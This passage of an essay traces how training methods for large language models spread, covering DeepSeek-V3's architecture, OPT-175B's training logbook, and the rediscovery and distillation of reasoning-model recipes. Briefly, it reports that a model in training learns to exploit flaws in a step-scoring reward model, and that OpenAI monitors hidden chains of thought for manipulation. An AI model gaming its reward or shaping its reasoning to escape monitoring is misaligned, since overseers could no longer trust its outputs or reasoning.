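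On the other hand, researchers could have managed with less compute than they used. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner, as speedrun contestants do. But Barnett's method misses most of the compute that other teams later use to make a technique work at scale, as Moonshot did with Muon. It also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind an idea, techniques used after pretraining, and everything that closed laboratories didn't publish. Companies also tend to cite their own work, which may inflate DeepSeek's share of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for V3.

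Even so, his figures give a rough idea of how much computation publication saves a rival. The reported experiments behind DeepSeek's five techniques used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a sixth of V3's final training run. A laboratory that reads the papers can skip at least that much computation, plus an unknown amount that DeepSeek used on ideas that failed.

### The models that copied it

Moonshot AI acknowledged that the design of *Kimi K2*, released seven months after V3, was similar to DeepSeek's. It kept V3's 61 layers, network width, expert size and latent attention, and ran its own experiments on the parts it thought worth changing.

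Moonshot's largest change was to raise the number of experts from 256 to 384, while still using eight per token. Its tests on small models showed that more experts lowered the loss for the same training compute. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with V3's ratio of 32 experts for each one in use needed 1.15 times as much compute as a model with a ratio of 48. Moonshot also cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. Doubling them again would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have added 83% to the computation needed to run the model at a length of 128,000 tokens. The cache would have stayed the same size, because all the heads read from the same compressed vector.

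Moonshot was more cautious about 8-bit training than DeepSeek. It stored some activations in 8-bit format, using DeepSeek's groups of 128, but calculated at higher precision because early trials had suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might hurt performance. DeepSeek's detailed description and good test results were apparently not enough to persuade another expert team to take the risk.

The two companies' models share software. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, the configuration file of the later Kimi-K2.7-Code specifies DeepSeek-V3's program class for its text model and the same style of expert routing. A programmer who has already made V3 run fast has much less work to do to speed up Kimi. This is a reason to copy the architecture even if another design would be slightly better.

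SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, had less time to experiment. It built A.X K1 in about four months for a government programme to develop national AI models. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with latent attention and the same number of layers (61) and attention heads (64) as Kimi K2, but with only 192 experts to suit a fixed computing budget.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | A.X K1 | Kimi K3 |
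|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 519 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters in use per token | 37 billion | 33 billion | 33 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Experts (picked per token) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) | 192 (8) | 896 (16) |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 | 96 |
| Layers with latent attention | all | all | all | 24 |

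By mid-2026, models built on DeepSeek-V3's recipe had begun to depart from it. Moonshot AI's public model description, *Kimi K3*, lists latent attention in only 24 of the model's 93 layers. The other 69 use Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention, which summarizes earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Based on the released configuration file, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds latent attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's claim that this and other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the model's predecessor, but that figure also includes gains from better data.

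Other laboratories also copied DeepSeek's later work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company added to its models in 2025, uses a small component called an indexer to select which earlier tokens receive full attention. SK Telecom's second model combines the indexer with a form of gated attention that other researchers had published. Each token attends to only 2,048 earlier positions, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists two DeepSeek techniques, latent and sparse attention, in Zhipu's GLM-5.4, which it dates to November 2026. Zhipu added a second pass through 28 of the model's 78 layers.

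Latent attention has not become the norm, however. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts grouped-query attention or a close relative in 96 of 138 models. Many of those are small, and some are older than V3, so the count is weak evidence of what developers of very large models now prefer. It is hard to tell how much the written report contributed to the copying, because DeepSeek also released V3's weights and configuration file.

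### What DeepSeek left out

The largest omission is the training data. DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematics and programming, covered more languages and removed repetition. It doesn't list the sources, their proportions or the filtering rules, so none of the laboratories that reused the architecture could copy the data. If better text has contributed more than better recipes since 2019, as Patel and Han found on small models, the data DeepSeek withheld may be more valuable than the recipe it published.

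DeepSeek also says little about what failed. An appendix does describe one failure, which can help readers avoid repeating it. A 16-billion-parameter test model broke down when the engineers used 128-by-128 blocks to group some of the numbers that flow backward through the network during training. They suspected the cause was a few tokens producing far larger values than the rest. But DeepSeek doesn't explain why it chose 256 experts or 128 heads, or what else it tried, and Moonshot had to run its own tests to learn that half as many heads worked nearly as well. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) identifies several other questions that DeepSeek's ablations don't settle.

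The $5.6 million figure is incomplete in the same way. DeepSeek states that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and ablations, so it is roughly the cost of following the recipe once it has been developed.

DeepSeek also did not publish a log of the run. It reports that the loss never jumped beyond recovery and that the engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, but this does not help a team whose own run starts to fail.

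## The OPT-175B logbook and later open training records

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to give outside researchers a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. It also released the training code and a 114-page logbook that its on-call engineers had kept during the run, the kind of log that DeepSeek withheld. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, largely followed the architecture and settings that OpenAI had published two years earlier, but they still needed two months of repairs to complete one run.

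### Two months of restarts

Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Together, that is nearly two restarts a day. Engineers replaced over 100 machines during the run, which used only 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight chips per machine.

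Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, estimated that OPT-175B would have taken about 33 days to train without interruptions, based on the 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP the run needed and the speed Meta had reported. Training took 63 calendar days, or 56 according to Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, so the chips were training the model only 52% to 59% of the time. In one incident, the cloud provider accidentally deleted the entire cluster while restocking spare machines, according to a logbook entry quoted by readers in a forum discussion that nharada started.

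Larger clusters fail more often, but engineers now repair much less by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled about 99% of them automatically.

### How the engineers dealt with a divergence

The harder problem was divergence, in which the loss climbs and doesn't come back down. The engineers' main clue came from a safeguard in the arithmetic. OPT's weights were 16-bit numbers, and the smallest positive value in that format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ would round to zero. To avoid this, the program multiplied the loss by a scale factor before computing the gradients, then divided the factor out afterwards. A factor of 1,024 would raise that gradient to about 1 × 10⁻⁵, which the format can hold. If a gradient became too large for the format, the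 program reduced the factor and tried again with the next batch.

When the loss diverged, the engineers saw that the scale factor had crashed to zero and that the activations in the model's final layer had jumped. A factor below 1 means that gradients are overflowing even without amplification. So the engineers chose a checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They lowered the learning rate and restarted from there, and the loss began to fall again.

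They changed the learning rate several times in this way. They had planned to raise it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to a tenth of that. The planned peak may have been part of the trouble. Among Meta's smaller OPT models, the peak rate fell or stayed the same as size increased, reaching 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the model with 66 billion parameters, but it went back up for the largest model.

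The engineers tried other remedies too, with mixed results:

- Early in training, they lowered the limit for gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size, from 1.0 to 0.3. A gradient of size 3 then shrank to 0.3 instead of 1. This made training more stable.
- They replaced AdamW with plain SGD, but learning soon stalled and they switched back.
- They reset the scale factor, which rescued the run after some divergences but not others.
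- They installed a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software, which eased the growth of the activations and also made training faster.

The paper covers all this in three short paragraphs and refers readers to the logbook for details. It also omits some reasons. For example, it says that the models use ReLU, an old and simple activation function, but not why. A reader who published notes on the project, pushpendre, explains that the team couldn't get a newer function, swish, to work well in arithmetic that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. This would be useful to anyone planning a similar run, though a team using a different 16-bit format might not have the same problem.

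Most of the reasons recorded in the logbook are guesses. Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, reproduces Zhang's summary of a talk on the run, in which Zhang warns that the experiments will look "rather haphazard" because there wasn't enough computing time to test every choice. After a divergence, the engineers couldn't rerun training from a different checkpoint at the old learning rate to see which of the two changes had mattered. So the logbook is good evidence of what they did and saw, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

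### What later teams recorded

BigScience, an international collaboration led by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had kept a public chronicle since 2021. Before training its main model, BLOOM, it tested its methods on a model with 104 billion parameters, whose training kept breaking down. The project uploaded that run's logs every hour, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, so outsiders could follow the run almost live.

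Many of BigScience's attempted repairs failed or only partly worked. Halving the learning rate helped, but at step 11,500 the loss jumped and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Changing the random seed usually just moved the problem to another point in the run. Normalizing the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, worked better. This step has its own weights, so a team can add it only at the start of training, as BigScience did with BLOOM.

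Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the final run, which took three and a half months on 384 chips, with 32 in reserve. It also shows why teams can't keep every checkpoint. BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, but a full checkpoint, which also includes the optimizer's state, takes up 2.3 terabytes, so one hundred full checkpoints would fill 230 terabytes.

Other teams have published less of the daily work. Tsinghua KEG (2022), a research group at Tsinghua University, released a timeline of the main problems it met while training GLM-130B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models since 2024, along with charts of the training runs. A note on one page of charts, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, says that the loss jumped repeatedly but always recovered quickly, so the engineers let the run continue.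 They later blamed an unlucky set of random starting weights, because the loss of the model's twin did not jump in this way. That explanation is plausible, but the twins also ran on different hardware.

Marin, an open project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, goes further by planning its experiments in public before running them. In a retrospective on Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, the team writes that it chose the Llama 3 tokenizer because it had outperformed two others in a test. The team also admits that its batch size schedule, which rose from 4 million tokens per step to 12 million and then 16 million, wasn't part of the original plan.

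The notes on Marin's 32-billion-parameter model read much more like the OPT logbook. The loss had jumped several times and recovered, but after what Marin calls a "Bad Spike" it settled at a higher level than before, and the engineer writing the notes didn't know why. The team went back and skipped the step where the spike had happened, but that didn't help. Switching to the Muon optimizer looked great at first, but that run later went wrong too. Finally, the team added QK-Norm to the architecture in the middle of training, keeping the weights learned so far, and this stopped the spikes.

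Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written after the event, explains how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. After a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The engineers found that chips holding different parts of the model had all used the same random seed, and they restarted the run from the beginning.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | OLMo | Marin | SmolLM3 |
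|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources listed | Partly released | Released | Released | Released |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not in the 2022 release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Selected |
| Reasons for decisions | Often, as guesses | Often | Some | Yes | Yes, in hindsight |

A guide is far easier to use than a 114-page logbook, but its writers already know how the training turned out and can leave out wrong guesses that seemed sensible at the time. An engineer with a failing run doesn't yet know which guesses are wrong, and may learn more from the logbook.

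More recent advice from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government laboratory, is meant to make changes easier to check. Its engineers maintain their own version of an open training program and regularly merge in other people's updates. Before using a merged version, they run a short test in which the loss, gradient size and peak memory use must all match the old version's exactly, so any difference points to the software. The OPT team changed its software in the middle of a failing run, so it could not make such a clean comparison. Argonne also advises drawing every batch from a fixed mixture of data sources. If a team feeds in one source after another, the model forgets the earlier ones, and the team must also tune the order.

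### The value of failed attempts

A day on 992 A100s costs about $26,000 at $1.10 per chip per hour, which pushpendre gives as one of the lowest rental prices. A fix that looks good for two days and then fails has cost over $50,000, and the next team may well try it too if nobody has written it down. Much more can be wasted before a run. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that research and development can in some cases take ten times the resources of training the final model. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took a little over half as much computing as the main run.

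Failures also show where a method stops working. Marin's failed attempt to rescue an unstable run with Muon gives some reason to doubt that the method will work, at least when the model has already trained for a long time with another optimizer. Someone who had read only about Kimi K2 might not expect this. The evidence is weak because Marin made only one attempt, and the team said it needed to spend more time with Muon on small models.

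Few teams publish training logbooks. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *ML Engineering*, list public logbooks from only six training efforts between 2021 and 2023. Two of the six are BigScience's, and one is a section of an ordinary paper. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described a "file drawer problem", in which researchers publish the studies that find an effect and leave the rest in a drawer. The speedrun's list of records has the same bias. Teams that train models face further obstacles to reporting failures. Ruling out a bug takes more computing time, which is hard to justify for an idea the team has already dropped, and the Yale speedrunners found it hard even on a tiny model. A frank log also makes a competent team look disorganized, and a company may prefer to let its rivals repeat its mistakes.

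### Did anyone use the records?

Meta AI later said that it hoped the notes and logbook would help newcomers, which is only an intention. Marin offers better evidence. Its engineers were using a safeguard taken from Ai2's OLMo 2, which skips an update when training suddenly behaves very differently from the preceding steps. Ai2 had published both the method and the code, and Marin could adopt it without Ai2's engineers in the room. (It didn't prevent the Bad Spike.)

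Reports of instability have also led to new research. Google DeepMind researchers found that raising the learning rate in small models reproduced two kinds of instability that other teams had described in large ones. Other groups can now study these failures without paying for a huge run. Those earlier reports were in ordinary papers, though, so this is evidence for publishing failures in general more than for publishing day-by-day logs.

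These are only examples, and none shows how much computing the next team saved. A run with a complete record also may not be worth copying. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tasks Meta tested and did worse on three, even though it was trained with more recent hardware and software.

### Procedural knowledge libraries

The logbooks are hard to search. An engineer looking for every past attempt to fix a divergence has to read several long documents in different formats. *Procedural Knowledge Libraries* (Oderinwale, 2025) proposes storing research as a structured history that records the purpose and outcome of each step, including failed steps.

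The proposal starts with Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine short blocks of code with their results and written comments. Software would split a notebook into small units, infer from the code what each one does (loading data, for example, or training a model), and number the units to record the order of events. It would then store only the changes between versions. In Oderinwale's example, the library keeps a failed training step, labeled with the intent "model training" and the outcome "failed convergence", next to its correction. A researcher whose model does worse than before could compare version 7 with version 4 and see that somebody had removed a tuning step and changed how the data was prepared.

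A library of this kind could have held an entry on OPT's switch to SGD, so that another team could find in seconds that the OPT team switched because training diverged, and that learning then stalled.

Oderinwale has a prototype and names several drawbacks, but hasn't yet measured them. Continuous recording takes storage and processing time. Researchers would have to learn new concepts and tools and fit the recording into their working habits. The histories may also contain passwords or unpublished results, so somebody has to control access to them.

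Software can record changes automatically, but the reason for a change is usually in somebody's head. Unless that person writes it down, readers have only the code and must guess its purpose. An engineer fixing a broken cluster at night has little time to write explanations, which mostly help strangers. The OPT team apparently recorded theirs by adding entries to the top of a shared document, which takes almost no effort but produces notes that nobody can query.

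Notes may also make sense only to their author. Oderinwale counts a record as complete if a "qualified interpreter", someone whose knowledge of the field is comparable to the author's, can reconstruct the procedure from it. By this standard, the OPT logbook might be complete for an engineer who has trained a large model and nearly useless to a newcomer, whom Meta hoped to help. Oderinwale accepts that the libraries can't capture tacit knowledge directly, and a fixed set of labels wouldn't help the newcomer, because "failed convergence" means little to someone who has never watched a loss curve fail to converge. The case for these libraries is stronger for teams that already know the work and want to avoid repeating one another's experiments, provided that recording a reason takes no longer than writing a line in a shared document.

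## Reasoning models: a method withheld, rediscovered, published and copied

OpenAI published no logbook, recipe or weights when it announced o1 in September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports results on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

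### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI said in the announcement that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient and showed that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. It also published several chains of thought in full. But it didn't say how it had scored the attempts, which problems or algorithm it had used, or how much computing the training took.

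In an October talk, three of o1's contributors, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), covered the same skills, such as breaking a problem into steps and correcting errors. Outsiders could at least see where the idea came from. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggested thinking of o1 as an extension of the 2022 trick of telling models to think step by step, which researchers found improved their answers.

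OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. One reason it gave was safety. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it couldn't train the model to make that reasoning look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason. Full chains of thought would have been excellent training data for a rival, as DeepSeek later demonstrated with its own models' chains of thought.

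### The early guesses

In November 2024 Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University set out four possible explanations of o1. The simplest was guess and check, in which the developers let the model try a problem, check its final answer, and train it on the attempts that got it right. The others were that a second model scored each step of the reasoning, that a search program explored many possible continuations, and that the developers taught the model to correct itself.

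Many early replications used the more complicated options. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released the same month, used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches of a solution and concentrates on the promising ones. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first built trees of reasoning steps using a scoring model. The group then simply trained a model on o1's outputs, and reported that this model could beat the preview version of o1 on AIME.

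OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged the complicated guesses. The best AIME result it reported, 93%, came from using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. But the function was choosing among the finished model's answers, and OpenAI need not have used one to train o1.

DeepSeek tried two of the same ideas, scoring each reasoning step and tree search, but gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, explains why. Individual steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and judging whether they were right was harder. The model in training also learns to exploit flaws in the model that scores its steps. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on poor solutions.

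DeepSeek adds that its failures don't show that these methods can't work. The early guesses were more complicated than necessary, but OpenAI hasn't published o1's training method, so o1 may still use some of those techniques.

Small groups, such as those at universities, could also have tried the right method on a small model and reasonably concluded that it didn't work. DeepSeek's first experiments, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

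### The published method

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a first version of the paper on 20 January 2025. In the same week, Moonshot AI published a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, which also did not use tree search or step-by-step scoring. The two companies had apparently found much the same method independently.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had not been fine-tuned. A program could check the answers to all the training problems, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on a set of tests. For a mathematics problem, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. R1-Zero was also rewarded for separating its reasoning from its answer, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

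The training program then has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That model is typically about as large as the first, which makes it expensive, and its task is difficult when the first model may later revise what it has written. DeepSeek had published an alternative in February 2024, seven months before o1. It is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it needs no second model because it compares several answers to the same question with one another. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

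Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives four answers to a question and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare success or failure has the largest effect. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

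The program adjusts the model to maximize the following quantity, averaged over the answers:

min(ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

Here ρᵢ is the probability the adjusted model gives to answer i, divided by the answer's probability when it was generated. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round, which prevents sudden large changes. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek used a very small β of 0.001.

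R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Some of the increase in score and length was not spontaneous, since both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

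R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. The resulting model scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and a second round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing the data took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of DeepSeek's estimate for training V3. Both figures leave out earlier experiments.

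### The gap between 30% and 47%

DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a public model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47% on AIME. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to do the same. Their first run with GRPO reached only 30%. They note that other groups had similar trouble, and suggest that the R1 paper may have left out critical details.

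They then added five fixes, one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Added by this fix |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36% | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| Skip questions with nothing to teach | 50% | 8 |

The first and third fixes deal with answers that reach the maximum length. The program normally cuts these off and marks them as failures, which can mislead the model when its reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues first ignored such answers. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to a full point at 20,480.

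The second fix addresses a loss of variety in the model's answers. In early runs, its answers to a question soon became almost identical, leaving GRPO little to compare. Clipping favours tokens the model already prefers: with ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, whereas a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit unchanged.

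The original formula averages over each answer's tokens first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns too little from good long answers and isn't penalized enough for rambling ones. Weighting all tokens equally corrects this, though Yu and colleagues kept the fix mainly because it made training more stable.

The last fix follows from the advantage formula. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and these questions no longer contribute to training. The program discards them, along with questions the model always gets wrong, and samples more until the batch is full.

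The size of each gain depends on the order in which the fixes were added, because each version keeps the earlier ones. The smallest gains may also be noise. The exam has only 15 questions, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points, and Yu and colleagues list only one score for each version, averaged over 32 attempts. The overall rise from 30% to 50% is much less likely to be noise. It also took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run.

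Yu and colleagues released their code and 17,000 training problems. Mathematical answers are hard to check automatically when they can be written in several forms, so they had a language model rewrite each question to have a whole-number answer. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question said that the answer had the form k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

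A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. It adds much that the January version lacked, including the learning rates, the makeup of the training problems, the cost, and the value of ε. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, ε was 10, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% before clipping. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a lower value can hurt performance, and credits one researcher, Zhibin Gou, with proposing such a wide clipping range.

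ByteDance's team, unaware of this, had found the same problem and made a much smaller change. The revised paper doesn't give ε for the 32-billion-parameter run, so it's unclear how much of the gap ε explains. Answer length may explain more, because DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer in that run and so probably cut off fewer answers.

The January paper could have given both numbers in one sentence but didn't, so they were what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. ByteDance's team had to run experiments to work around their absence. Some gaps remain even after peer review. The revised paper says that DeepSeek has released its training data, but it has a placeholder instead of the web address.

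### Distillation

Developers who didn't want to run reinforcement learning could copy a model that already reasoned well. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized distillation in 2015 by training a small network to match all the probabilities that a larger one gave. The version now common for reasoning models needs only the larger model's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to minimize

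L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives it. This is the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to text that another model wrote. Anyone who can buy access to a model can therefore distil it, unless the company that runs it notices.

DeepSeek compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled version trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems for which DeepSeek had kept only the correct answers.

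| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Even ByteDance's improved recipe, which reached 50% on AIME, is far behind the distilled model. Distillation also took little compute. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. By the formula C = 6ND, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them two or three times takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the teacher, which has to be trained first.

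A distilled model acquires the teacher's skill at the kinds of problem in the examples, along with habits such as checking a result. Its developer doesn't learn the scoring rules, the value of ε or what failed. Like Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride without knowing how balance works, the developer has the skill without the explanation. To get a student better than the teacher, the developer still has to learn reinforcement learning or find a better teacher. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

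Distillation also affects measurements of progress. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason, because small models improve whenever the large models they are distilled from do. If so, the decline depends on large models continuing to improve.

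### Accusations of copying

Days after R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

DeepSeek's revised paper answers part of this charge. It says that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining, but the denial doesn't cover fine-tuning.

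The technical evidence is better. V3's training text ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI never showed users o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way. (DeepSeek's earlier attempts with small models had failed, but the method evidently can work on one that specializes in mathematics.) So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that has never seen o1's text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' replications suggested it didn't need to be.

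Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Some of the prompts it attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be one way to get around a hidden chain of thought. OpenAI sent a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month.

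Critics replied that American companies had also trained on other people's writing without permission. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect whether the copying happened. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim because only the company has the account records. The three cases seem to differ in scale. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Around 150,000 exchanges could help with particular skills but seem unlikely to account for most of a model's ability.

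### Less publication, and how long a secret lasts

o1 was part of a longer move away from publication. In 2020 OpenAI had described GPT-3 in enough detail for Meta to base OPT-175B on it. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI that it considered strategic for six months, and had made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. Google had published the Transformer eight years earlier.

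The average score on Stanford University's transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though Stanford had also changed some of the questions. Not every company has become less transparent. DeepSeek's and SK Telecom's training recipes are among the most detailed public ones for very large models in 2026, while the leading American companies mostly publish test results and risk assessments for their new models and say little about how they trained them.

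OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gave it little extra time. DeepSeek published a working method 130 days after OpenAI announced the model, and ByteDance's team released code and data eight weeks after that. Google DeepMind's reported six-month publication delay is longer than those 130 days. OpenAI's lead was also longer than 130 days, because it had the method before it announced the model.

This secret was unusually easy to rediscover. PPO dated from 2017, and DeepSeek had already published GRPO. Mathematics problems with known answers were plentiful, and the final training runs were cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. Rivals also learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute, so they could invest in it with some confidence. A company that discovered a method like this and said nothing would probably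 keep its lead for longer, unless a departing employee took the idea to a rival.

Secrets that depend on private data or very large experiments should also last longer, because a rival can't find them with a good guess and a few hundred thousand dollars. Outsiders usually learn that a secret existed when somebody rediscovers or reveals it, so the known cases are mostly ones that didn't last. Four months is therefore better evidence of how quickly a secret can get out than of how long a typical one lasts.

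## Lasers, aircraft and nuclear weapons: expertise that writing did not preserve

DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model without visits from OpenAI's staff. In some other fields, outsiders have failed to reproduce existing work even with far more help. The best-documented cases come from physics laboratories, weapons plants and an aircraft factory.

### The TEA laser

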